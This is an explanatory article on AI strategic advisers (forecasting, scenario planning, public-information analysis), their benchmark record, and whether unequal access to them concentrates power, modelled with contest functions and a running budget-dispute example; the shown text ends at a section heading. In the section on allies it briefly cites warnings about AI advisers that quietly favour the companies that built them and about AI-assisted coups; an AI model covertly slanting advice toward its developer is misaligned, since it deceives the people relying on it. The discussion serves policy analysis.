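# Uneven access to AI strategic advisers and the concentration of power

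## What AI strategic advisers are and what uneven access to them means

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that a person or an institution uses to decide how to compete or cooperate with other actors. A government might use one to forecast whether a neighbouring state will sign a treaty. A company might use one to plan its response to a competitor's price cut, or to draft and negotiate an offer. Most of today's advisers run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can read documents, search the web and reason in prose. Whether such a program is a strategic adviser depends on how someone uses it. A chatbot that corrects a minister's spelling becomes one when she asks it which of her opponents would accept a compromise.

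Some researchers hope that these systems will help governments, parliaments and the public make good decisions while AI changes quickly. Often the same researchers worry that the help will go mostly to those who already have the best models, computing power and information. This would favor executives over legislatures, AI companies over their regulators, and strong states over weak ones. How justified the worry is depends partly on facts about the tools, such as how accurate they are and what else an office needs to benefit from them.

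This section uses a budget dispute as its running example. A president wants to cut an environmental agency's funding by a third. The president needs the legislature's approval for any spending, and the legislature refuses. If they don't reach a deal by the end of the financial year, the agency must close. The president's staff want to know how long the legislators will hold out, and which of them would change sides in return for a new hospital in their district. The legislature's staff want to know whether the president would really let the agency close, and whether the promised savings exist. These questions are all about what other people will do or what they are hiding. An AI system is a strategic adviser if it helps either side answer them, or if it drafts and negotiates the offers, so the agency's payroll software doesn't count, however good it is.

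### Forecasts, scenarios and public information

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, published the most concrete plans for such tools in February 2026. Its *Design sketches* describes three: a forecasting service, an automatic scenario planner and an automatic analyst of public information.

The forecasting service is called "ambient superforecasting". Superforecasters are the best human forecasters. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, recounted in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could tell events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. The proposed service would offer that skill through a search box. The system turns a user's plain-language question into several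 versions precise enough to score later and picks a few, perhaps with the user's help. For each version, it finds a reference class of comparable past cases, checks how often the event happened in them, searches for whatever makes the present case unusual, adds any private data the user supplies, and works out a probability. It then explains the forecast and warns how the precise question may differ from the one the user had in mind. In the budget dispute, the president's vague "will they give in?" might become "will the legislature pass a bill that funds the agency at 80% or less of last year's level before 1 October?" The reference class would be earlier standoffs of the same kind, and the private data might be a tally of wavering legislators kept by the president's party managers.

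Companies already sell something close to an AI strategic adviser. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a product from the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that the American rate of colds would halve by 2040. The product took five minutes, charged $8 and answered 7%, with 212 sources. A rival product from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. The three answers are similar but may all be wrong, and nobody can score them before 2040. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, published in December, describes Autocast, a tool from the forecasting website Metaculus that forecasts almost any question a user enters.

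According to Forethought, poor calibration is the main limit on such a service. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. Language models are inconsistently calibrated, and they often fail to flag questions that lie far from anything in their training. Some of the most important questions are of that kind, because past cases help least with them. But forecasting gives clear feedback, since developers can score every answer once the question resolves and train the next version on the scores.

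Scenario planning is useful when the president's staff care less about the single most likely outcome of a veto than about what could happen after it, and why. The user describes a situation and a proposed move. The system asks the user to make choices about the set-up, identifies the main actors and forces, and then simulates events step by step. At each step, a language model chooses what each actor does, as players do in a role-playing game, and another model, the "game master", determines the effects. The system runs the simulation hundreds of times and looks for patterns across the runs. The user can then question the results and try other moves.

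A basic version is easy to build and hard to check. Nobody can verify scenarios about 2030 until then, and a scenario can be coherent without being accurate. The game master is the weak point, as Forethought acknowledges, because any bias there affects everything that follows. If it tends to have voters blame the legislature when an agency closes, all several hundred simulated budget disputes will share that assumption, and the president will get a very firm answer that the simulations did nothing to support. Developers can test the method on historical episodes with known outcomes, but that only shows how well it works on similar episodes. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a short summary of the plans, a practitioner of strategic foresight argued that much of the value of scenario planning comes from having the relevant people think about the future together.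 If a machine gives them four options instead, they may lose the skill and miss an option that someone with local knowledge would have proposed.

The third tool automates open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means working out what is going on from publicly available information. It needs a database of facts about people and organisations and earlier inferences about them. When a news story arrives, an analysis engine relates it to the database and draws new inferences, and a summariser reduces them to about a page on likely incentives and hidden factors. A legislative aide could select the president's claim that the agency wastes money and see who would gain from closing it, what the president said about it five years ago, and which contractors stand to take over its work.

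Plausible theories about motives are easy to produce, and public information is often not enough to tell which is right. Forethought also concedes that people with private information will keep a big advantage, that such information matters most in the situations where there is most of it, and that automatic analysis gives everyone a new reason to be selective about what they reveal. It still guesses, though not confidently, that the tool would do more good than harm, because public analysis has so much room to improve.

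Advisers do more than forecast and analyze. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the overview of the series, also describes automatic briefings before a decision and automatic negotiation. In automatic negotiation, each party has a system that bargains for it, and a neutral system that sees both sides' confidential information looks for a deal that neither could safely propose. The president and the legislature might discover in an afternoon that both would accept a 10% cut if the agency kept its inspectors.

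The hope is that AI strategic advisers will help people stop improvising. Researchers at Forethought think that humanity does not know what it is doing about AI progress, and that if it came through in that state, it would be by luck rather than wisdom. Better foresight would show what the choices are, and automating it could let institutions keep up when events move too fast for human analysts. It might also shrink information gaps. If the president's office, the legislature and every newspaper can get a similar analysis of the proposed cut, it becomes harder to mislead any of them.

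That last benefit requires many people to have the tools, but Forethought expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, at least at first, because good results take time and may take a lot of computing. It also warns that the tools may help schemers and heavy spenders. Early sales fit this expectation. A founder of the start-up Preseen told The Straits Times, for its October 2026 article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Another start-up, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for the regulation of its sector and has worked for the British government.

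### The forecasting record in late 2026

Forecasting is the one part of an adviser's work that is publicly scored. In the longest-running comparison, Metaculus tests AI systems built by many developers ("bots") against professional human forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

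| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93 times in 100. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, AI systems came first, second and fifth in September 2026, the first time an AI system had won. Hindustan Times says that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only the next four months.

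In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already reported a likely tie on the institute's own benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The institute acknowledged that the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation, because its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the data fit parity better than an AI lead.

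Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. It fairly objected that the human baseline measured individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. It also pointed to the professionals' wide lead on Metaculus, but the summer result has since undercut that argument. Its strongest point is that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the testers showed it, which suggests that the model was mostly repeating them. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecaster median, reliably beat the price they saw. If that holds up, the market questions distinguish humans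 from machines rather poorly. Copying also matters for the budget dispute, because a forecast that repeats a public price gives neither side information that the other lacks.

So on short-term questions with a clear answer, the best AI systems and the best people are too close to tell apart. But the president's staff mostly have conditional questions, such as whether the legislature will give in if the president threatens a veto. Tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at such questions, and the experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November 2026 still put them below top superforecasters.

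Even a good conditional forecast may mislead about cause and effect. Presidents threaten vetoes when they expect to win, so threats and victories would go together even if the threats achieved nothing. A forecaster can try to isolate the effect of a threat by also conditioning on facts such as the president's popularity. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through, but a machine can do it with more computation. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something like this and that no study has measured how well it works. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

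AI progress is a worse gap in the forecasting record, because the hope was that advisers would help institutions keep pace with it. Year after year, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance. As an example, Astral Codex Ten cites the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. Some experts think these misses are one large correlated error that will correct itself. Others suspect that reasoning from past frequencies, which works almost everywhere else, fails in this field. Until this is settled, a legislature that asks its adviser how much to budget for overseeing AI should expect the answer to be too low.

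### Availability, quality, quantity and the ability to use

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three meanings of "access" to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The paper offers a framework without measurements, and the framework also applies well to advisers.

Availability means whether an actor has a working system at all. A legislature that forbids staff to put draft bills into an outside company's software has no adviser by its own choice, and Sharp and colleagues count such refusals as a lack of availability. They also distinguish a working agent from the underlying model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, but turning it into an adviser takes hardware and skilled people. Some developers also give their newest models to selected users first, a practice known as staged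 release.

A system's quality includes its ability to reason and plan, its speed and reliability, and its access to tools such as databases. Sharp and colleagues add disposition, the way a system tends to behave, because aggressive behavior that helps in a negotiation would hurt in customer service.

Quantity is the number of copies an actor can run. With one copy, the president's office can ask about the legislature as a whole, but with several hundred it can assign one to each legislator to read that person's votes, speeches and local newspapers overnight. Extra copies are worth far more when the system is good. Numbers alone may not be enough. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten. That team pooled weak and strong bots from many developers, so copies of one strong system might perform differently.

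Two offices can match on all of this and still get different results, because, as Sharp and colleagues write, some users will get more out of an identical agent. The ability to use an adviser consists of the staff, data, authority and habits that turn its output into better decisions, and the forecasting contests show how much it can matter. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that once everyone uses frontier models (the most capable ones at the time), the programs and instructions around the model make a much larger difference. Metaculus also reports that a plain model with a news search, which is roughly what an unskilled office would have, came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

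A good forecast also has to reach someone who acts on it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than knowing how to use them. Forethought argues that adoption also depends on a particular person inside an organisation staking their reputation on the new tool. In the president's office, one chief of staff can do that, but a legislature has rival parties and committees and may have nobody in that position.

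Private data could count as part of an AI system's quality or as part of the ability to use it. Sharp and colleagues list proprietary databases among the tools that make an agent better, and Mantic gives its system paywalled material. But if the president and the legislature swapped AI systems overnight, only some of the data would move with them. Data that would move belongs to quality, and data that would stay behind belongs to the ability to use. A subscription to a commercial database would move, while the ministries' unpublished accounts, the sort of data the budget dispute depends on, would stay.

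### Same model, different secrets

Suppose that both sides have the same model and can run it as much as they like, but only the president's budget office knows that the agency has an unspent reserve that would keep it open for two months. The legislature's adviser, working from past standoffs, estimates a 70% chance that the president will back down within two weeks. The president's adviser, which has information about the reserve, estimates 20%. (The figures are invented.) Both advisers reason equally well. The legislature's adviser might lower its estimate if the president seems oddly relaxed, but it cannot discover the reserve through more reasoning.

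Availability, quality and quantity are equal here, but the advice is still badly unequal. A definition based only on those three would not cover this inequality. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, because the legislature would benefit from a legal right to see the agency's accounts but not from a better model.

Equally capable models can even widen the gap. The note about the reserve may have sat in one of ten thousand files that no aide had time to open, but a machine can read them all. The opposite effect is also real. An office that had only newspapers and a small staff may gain more from automatic analysis of public records than an office that was already well informed, and Forethought's optimism rests on this. Which effect is larger depends on whether the deciding fact is public.

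### Same data, a hundred times the compute

Now suppose the two sides share every document, but the president's office spends a hundred times as much on inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. By the definition above, this is a difference in quantity if the money buys more copies of the model, and in quality if it buys one copy that works longer on each question. How much the extra compute helps depends on the task.

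A hundredfold larger budget may add little to the accuracy of a single probability. Suppose that the agency closes in 30% of a scenario planner's simulated futures. A hundred runs estimate that share with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and ten thousand runs reduce the error to about 0.46. But if the game master's assumptions are off by ten points, both offices are wrong by about ten points, even though the president paid more. The gain may also be small for causal forecasts. If their cost doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, because the number of combinations doubles, a hundredfold budget pays for only six more facts (2^6 is 64, and 2^7 is 128).

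The result of the September Metaculus Cup is consistent with this. Hindustan Times reports that the winner, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he built his bot in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data, and that he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This is only suggestive, because one tournament involves a good deal of luck and the funding totals don't show how much the start-ups spent on inference. Sharp and colleagues leave the general question open. They describe a "pay-to-perform" market in which premium customers get better reasoning and faster answers, but they also note that returns may diminish and that cheap systems may become good enough for many tasks.

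With a hundred times the compute, the president's staff can also examine a hundred times as many possible offers, and perhaps find an unusual combination of a bridge, a tax change and a delayed cut that splits the opposition. Each extra run may turn up something new, rather than re-estimating the same number. Prediction markets offer a rough parallel. AI systems made large profits there without clearly beating the best humans, and Astral Codex Ten points to their speed and diligence, which let them bet on hundreds of markets a week when a person might need hours to find and model one. Speed would also help if the other side made a new offer at midnight, because an office that could check a thousand variations by breakfast would have an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. A hundredfold gap in compute may therefore make almost no difference when both sides ask the same question, but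 a large difference when one side can ask far more questions.

### Power concentration

Power concentration means that fewer people come to hold a growing share of the ability to decide for others, lawfully or otherwise. It differs from income inequality, which concerns what people earn, and from market concentration, which concerns how much of a market a few firms control. Sharp and colleagues separately discuss the possible shift of income from labour to the owners of AI, the rise of "superstar firms" with the most data and agents, and the influence of well-resourced groups on politics.

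The budget dispute shows why the distinction is needed. If the president learns to win such disputes every year, control over public spending moves from several hundred elected people to one office, even if nobody gets richer and no company grows. Conversely, a single firm might sell the same adviser to both sides. The firm would then have a monopoly and a worrying hold on both sides, but the balance between president and legislature would stay the same. Keeping the terms separate also makes it possible to tell when wealth or market position has turned into political power, as often happens.

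The signs of concentration are a lasting increase in what the president can do without anyone's consent, and a lasting fall in how often those whose consent the law still requires manage to withhold it. The legislature may keep every formal right and still lose power in the second way, if the president's staff know each year, before the talks begin, which members will give way and what they will want in return. A single lost vote is not enough to show concentration, because legislatures often lose arguments to presidents, and sometimes they should. Nor would anyone lose power if both sides' advisers merely helped them reach a deal in March that they would otherwise have reached in September.

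## When a better adviser turns into more power

If the president in the budget dispute gets a better adviser, the presidency does not automatically gain power. The legislature may get one too, or the advice may make no difference to who wins. The fear that AI strategic advisers will concentrate power rests on a chain of five claims:

1. Better advice improves an actor's results in contests with other actors.
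2. Actors who are already strong get better advice.
3. The gain is relative, so the others lose by it.
4. The strong can reinvest the gain in still better advice.
5. Existing checks do not offset any of this.

An advantage that nobody could reinvest would still shift power once. Reinvestment makes the shift grow, and weak checks let it last.

Forethought states two worries about misuse that cover part of this chain. The first is that the tools could help people scheme, meaning to make plans, some of them illegal, that serve the planner at the expense of the wider world. The second is that if the tools keep rewarding larger and larger spending on inference compute, the rich get richer, because whoever can afford the strongest foresight can use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else. Either problem can arise without the other, since a schemer can do harm even in a country where everybody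 has the same cheap adviser, and a rich office can pull ahead without scheming.

### A model of contests

Economists model lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns and wars as contests, in which each side puts in effort to raise its chance of winning a prize. A formula called a contest function turns those efforts into chances of winning. The most common one goes back to Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study how people compete for favours from government. In its simplest form, a side's chance of winning is its effective strength divided by the total effective strength of all sides. Effective strength is effort multiplied by how well the side turns effort into results, and an adviser can raise either.

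A more general version first raises every strength to some power m:

chance of side 1 = (strength 1)^m / [(strength 1)^m + (strength 2)^m]

The higher the exponent m, the less luck matters. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain in *Contest functions* that as m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort is irrelevant, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, however small its lead.

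Two arguments support dividing by the total, though neither shows that politics works this way. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the general form from a few axioms. The key axiom is, in effect, that if one contestant drops out, the others keep the same chances relative to each other. The second argument assumes that each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random number, and that the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution for the random numbers, the chances match the formula exactly.

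In this example, the president has a strength of 60 and the legislature 40. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows the president's chance of winning under several assumptions about how advisers change the two strengths. The last column uses an alternative formula, in which the chance depends on the difference between the strengths instead of their ratio. This formula is set so that the president also starts at 60%, and each further 20 points of lead multiplies the president's odds by 1.5.

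| What the advisers do | Strengths | Simple formula (m = 1) | Strengths squared (m = 2) | Difference formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 and 40 | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Triple both | 180 and 120 | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| Triple the president's, double the legislature's | 180 and 80 | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Triple only the president's | 180 and 40 | 82% | 95% | 94% |
| Add 60 points to each | 120 and 100 | 55% | 59% | 60% |

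In the simple formula, the form of the uplift decides whether advisers concentrate power or spread it. If advisers multiply both sides' strength by the same factor, the president's chance stays the same. If they add the same amount to each, the weaker side's chance rises. Even if the president gains 60 points and the legislature only 50, the president's chance falls from 60% to 57%. To raise that chance, the president has to gain more than one and a half times as much as the legislature, because that is the ratio of their starting strengths. So evidence that strong actors gain more from AI doesn't show that they gain power from it, since their gains may be only proportional to their existing strength, or smaller.

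Real advisers probably both multiply the strength a side already has and add a similar amount to every side. An adviser that makes every aide three times as productive multiplies strength, and so does one that reads files only the president's office holds. An adviser that gives each side a competent economist adds roughly the same to each, and this may matter more to a committee that never had an economist.

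The result also depends on the type of contest. Squaring the strengths makes every unequal multiplication more dangerous. Under the difference formula, tripling both sides helps the president, because a 20-point lead becomes a 60-point lead. If that formula is right and advisers multiply what each side already has, giving everybody identical advisers could concentrate power. Not every difference formula has this property. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, characterise a family that can be scale invariant, meaning that tripling both sides changes nothing. They also claim that it avoids some drawbacks of the ratio formula. Nobody has estimated which version fits a dispute between a president and a legislature, so the table is most useful as a list of things to find out.

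### What more computing power buys

Better advice may not win contests, because its returns may diminish. Once an adviser is decent, a better one may change few decisions. The worry that the rich will get richer also depends on whether returns diminish, and some measurements of this exist for forecasting.

They mostly use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

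The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that forecasts each question several times and combines the answers. On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs lowered the error score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. On a larger and harder set of questions, the error fell sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen. As with the scenario planner's repeated runs, averaging cancels random scatter but not shared mistakes. If the runs are independent, the ForecastBench scores imply that averaging more of them could lower the error only to about 0.1135. Ten runs would therefore achieve nine tenths of the improvement possible from averaging, and a president's office that paid for a thousand would gain almost nothing more.

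News search improved the system's forecasts more than repetition did. On ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, the system scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with the best search. In a small live test on 64 prediction markets, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Simple arithmetic also helped more than repetition. The system's forecasts were too close to 50%, so its developers moved them further away with a fixed formula that turns 70% into about 81% and that any legislative aide could apply. This improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a statistical tie with the median superforecaster, who scored 0.1110 on the same questions.

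A good method can also make up for a weaker model. In Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, the AI system first has to find a quantitative model that gives a starting probability. It then lists whatever that model leaves out, and for each item states how much it should multiply the odds. Suppose that past standoffs suggest a 25% chance that the legislature will give in, which is odds of 1 to 3. The president's unusual popularity might double the odds, and a deadline after the election might cut them by a quarter. The result is odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance, and anyone can see which step to dispute. (These figures are invented.)

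With this method, the small model GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.1270 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, better than the 0.1342 that the full GPT-5.4 scored by searching and reasoning without it. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the full model did better even without the method, scoring 0.1028 to the small model's 0.1074. When both models used the method, the full model did better on both markets. An office with a weaker model can therefore overtake one with a stronger model by using a better method, but only until the other office adopts that method.

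Paying for a better model improves forecasts. FutureSearch, the start-up whose forecasts cost a few dollars, found that larger models consistently beat smaller ones from the same family on its own questions. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and GPT-5 Mini 0.155 (lower is better), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.165 and the smaller Flash 0.179. (Scores from different question sets are not comparable.) *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that predict the movements of road traffic. Accuracy kept improving as inference compute grew a thousandfold, but each model's improvement had a limit, and past a certain point switching to a larger model was more efficient. If political forecasting is like this, a rich office gains little from running the same adviser ever more often, but something from switching to a larger one.

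*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) is more pessimistic about buying a lead. One popular hypothesis is that inference compute can replace training compute, so that halving one and doubling the other gives the same performance. If so, exponentially growing spending on inference runs into the same diminishing returns as training. The paper allows that very large amounts of inference compute might produce something qualitatively different.

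These measurements cover forecasts of yes-or-no events and the paths of cars. None covers the search for a good offer or a clever plan, where the first section's rough argument suggested that extra compute might matter much more. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether the rich would get richer.

There may also be a limit to how accurate forecasting can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on box office takings. Perhaps most of the remaining uncertainty is chance. The post's author still puts about 70% on AI forecasting far better than the best humans. Sport may understate the room for improvement, because leagues deliberately keep matches even. In geopolitics, professional forecasters on Metaculus have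 already beaten uninformed guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

The post uses three loose analogies, one of them with chess, to estimate how much the best possible AI would improve on a good prediction market. If the market gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, the AI would give it between 54% and 62%. The author acknowledges that this is a rough calculation, done partly with AI help. He also expects a forecaster that good to be better at designing policy and at spotting dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and accuracy scores would not measure those gains.

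A few points of accuracy could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the contest. In a simple model, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to an exponent. With an exponent of 1, a side with strength 51 against 49 wins 51% of the time. With an exponent of 20, it wins 69% of the time. A vote that depends on one wavering legislator may be closer to the second case, since the side that correctly guesses what she wants for her vote gets the whole budget. Diminishing returns are therefore a good objection to the claim that money buys unlimited foresight, but a weaker objection to the claim that small differences in advice decide contests.

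### Cheap advisers

Strong actors often get better advice. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI companies already use some models they have not released, and access to the best models could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or if competition weakens. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess, from a reviewer with "minimal inside information", that AI companies already use unreleased models to help make strategic decisions. This is hearsay, though it would be odd if nobody at these companies had tried it.

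However, a cheap adviser may be good enough. A five-minute forecast already costs $8, and prices for a given level of ability keep falling. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress could leave a lasting cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his view that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for each time they want the benefit. He estimates that it takes 10,000 times more of this training to match what 100 times more inference (computing used to run the model) provides. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, replies that the data behind this are thin and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast.

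If that reply is right, the legislature can soon afford the adviser the president has today, but by then the president may have a better one. Suppose the legislature is always a year behind and a year of progress makes an adviser's user 50% stronger. Falling prices would then keep the gap from growing but wouldn't close it. The ratio of the president's strength to the legislature's would stay at 90 to 40, and the president would win 69% of the time.

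How much a constant lag behind the president's adviser matters depends on what the legislature needs to do. To check whether the president's promised savings exist, it needs an adviser good enough to read the accounts. A better adviser on the president's side doesn't make that check harder unless the president uses it to disguise the accounts. But to outbid the president for a wavering member, the legislature needs an adviser as good as the president's. Cheap tools that lag behind therefore protect the legislature's oversight better than its bargaining power.

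Inference compute could also spread power, which is the opposite of Forethought's worry. 80,000 Hours suggests that if progress came more from inference and less from enormous training runs, many more companies could reach the frontier, putting equally powerful AI in more hands. More companies could then sell good advisers even as the gap widened between buyers who can afford long inference runs and those who cannot.

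### Gains that nobody loses

A contest function divides a fixed prize, but many decisions change the size of the prize. If better advice reveals that the agency is about to miss an epidemic, both sides benefit. Suppose a settlement is worth 100 to the country when both sides are badly advised and 130 when both are well advised, and each side's share equals its chance of winning in the simple formula. If advisers raise the president's share from 60% to 65%, the legislature's share falls from 40% to 35%, but what it receives rises from 40 to 45.5, which is 35% of 130. The next section describes experiments that test how AI agents divide such gains when they bargain with each other.

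This objection is serious if the worry is that the weaker side ends up worse off. It is less convincing if the worry is about power, because the president still decides more than before. A legislature might reasonably accept that trade once to get the epidemic warning. Accepting it every year would be unwise, since the president may stop sharing the gains when nobody can require it.

Forethought's worry about scheming matters here because "all sides" usually means only the sides taking part in the negotiation. With excellent advisers, the president and the leaders of the legislature might discover that they would both be glad to close the agency's inspection unit, which has embarrassed each of them. Both would gain without outsmarting the other, but people who live near badly run factories, and who had no adviser in the negotiation, would lose. Giving the two negotiating parties more equal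 access to advisers would make such a deal easier to find.

### Reinvestment and slow institutions

Winning one budget dispute gives the president money and influence, some of which can buy better advice the next year. But reinvestment doesn't always widen the gap. If each side gains strength every year in proportion to its share of the winnings, so that the president adds 60 points and the legislature 40, the split stays at 60 to 40. The gap widens only if winning increases the rate at which existing strength grows. If the president's strength grows by 60% in the first year and the legislature's by 40%, and later growth rates follow each new share, the president's chance of winning rises from 60% to 63%, then 67%, then 72%. These numbers are again only illustrative.

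Early evidence suggests that gains in AI forecasting can compound. FutureSearch collected 52,000 findings from 4,517 earlier forecasting explanations on 1,515 questions and let AI forecasters look up the relevant ones. Accuracy improved as the library grew from 100 findings upward, both for an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 5 and for one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, calls the result preliminary. If it holds, each question answered makes the next answer a little better. But the library belongs to the seller, who would improve the advice of both sides in the budget dispute if it served both. The president would gain an advantage only if the president's office built a private library from its own cases.

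Compounding would be strongest in AI companies. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI systems could do AI research, each generation might speed up the next, and one developer might pull far ahead. It also says this process might fizzle or never start, in which case trailing companies could catch up.

Slow adoption is a reason to expect much weaker feedback in ordinary institutions. Forethought thinks demand for some of the tools may stay weak until they are very good. Trust is the hardest part of adoption, because it should rest on a track record, which takes years to build. A president who wins money for advisers in one budget may not have better decisions to show for it by the next, and in the meantime others can copy whatever worked.

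Slow adoption protects the weak only if the strong are also slow. A president's office can supply a single champion for a new tool, which a legislature may lack. If slowness comes mainly from having to get many people to agree, the institutions built to share power will be the slowest to adopt.

### Allies

Laws, courts, elections and the press all limit what a better-advised president can do. 80,000 Hours worries that today's checks were designed for a world where actors had more equal abilities and everything ran on human labour, and its extreme case is a coup. In a less extreme case, AI could help the president run a separate persuasion campaign for every legislator, with a tailored offer and help with re-election, though the organisation says nobody yet knows how well this would work.

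Its main ground for optimism is that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power. That includes most powerful people, who could lose everything to a more powerful rival. In the contest model, allies can make up for a rival's gain in strength. Suppose only the president's strength has tripled, so the legislature has 40 against 180 and wins 18% of the time. If state governors and a federation of unions with a combined strength of 80 join the legislature, their side wins 40% of the time, as the legislature originally did.

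If the contest is more decisive, uniting matters even more. With squared strengths, the president would win 91% of the time against two separate opponents of strength 40, and 84% of the time if they acted together. Opponents can make this gain without a better adviser, as long as their agreement holds.

Agreements like this often don't hold. Each member would prefer the others to bear the costs of resisting, and a well-advised president can find the member who will settle for the least and make them an offer. People must also notice what is happening before they can unite against it. 80,000 Hours warns that rapid change, deliberate deception, and AI advisers that quietly favour the companies that built them could keep people from noticing. But the same technology could help governors and unions find each other and draft a common position, work that weak actors often lack the staff to do.

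Some checks work because nothing happens unless enough people agree. The simple formula leaves this out because one side always wins. Jia and colleagues describe a version that adds a constant to the two sides' total strength, which leaves some chance that neither wins. Suppose the president wants a new emergency power, the legislature wants to restrict the existing ones, and the constant is 100. With strengths of 60 and 40, the president wins 30% of the time, the legislature wins 20%, and the law stays as it is the other 50%. If advisers triple both strengths, the president wins 45% of the time, the legislature wins 30%, and the law stays as it is only 25%. The president is still 1.5 times as strong as the legislature, but is now much more likely to get the new power. This result assumes the obstacles to changing the law don't grow as the advisers improve. A two-thirds majority rule may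 be such a fixed obstacle, and better advisers would help both sides get around it.

### Measuring the shift

To test any of this, researchers need a measure of power. Resources such as money, chips and staff are easiest to count, but the political scientist Robert Dahl offered a stricter definition in 1957, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On this view, a full description of A's power covers A's resources, how A uses them, which of B's actions A can affect, and how much more likely B becomes to take those actions. Researchers have proposed an index of AI-related power along these lines for companies, governments, universities and the public, but experts would still have to supply the numbers.

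In the budget dispute, counting the president's chips would not show whether any legislator votes differently because of them. Counting victories is a better measure, but it can overstate or understate the president's power. A president with an accurate adviser avoids fights that would end in defeat, so the success rate rises even if no legislator has become easier to persuade. A legislature that correctly expects to lose may approve the cut without a fight, so the president's win goes uncounted.

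## What experiments show about stronger and weaker AI advisers

A better adviser can increase the joint gain from a deal, which economists call the surplus, or win its user a larger share of it. Suppose the president would accept any cut to the agency's budget of 5% or more, and the legislature would accept any cut up to 15%. A better adviser might move the deal from 8% to 12%, which only changes how the two sides divide the surplus. Or it might notice that the legislature cares mostly about the inspectors and the president mostly about the headline figure, and propose a 12% cut that spares every inspector. This deal increases the surplus, and the legislature may prefer it to a plain 8% cut.

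Several research groups have had stronger and weaker AI agents bargain with each other. Their results depend heavily on whether the total surplus was fixed or could grow.

### Anthropic's office market

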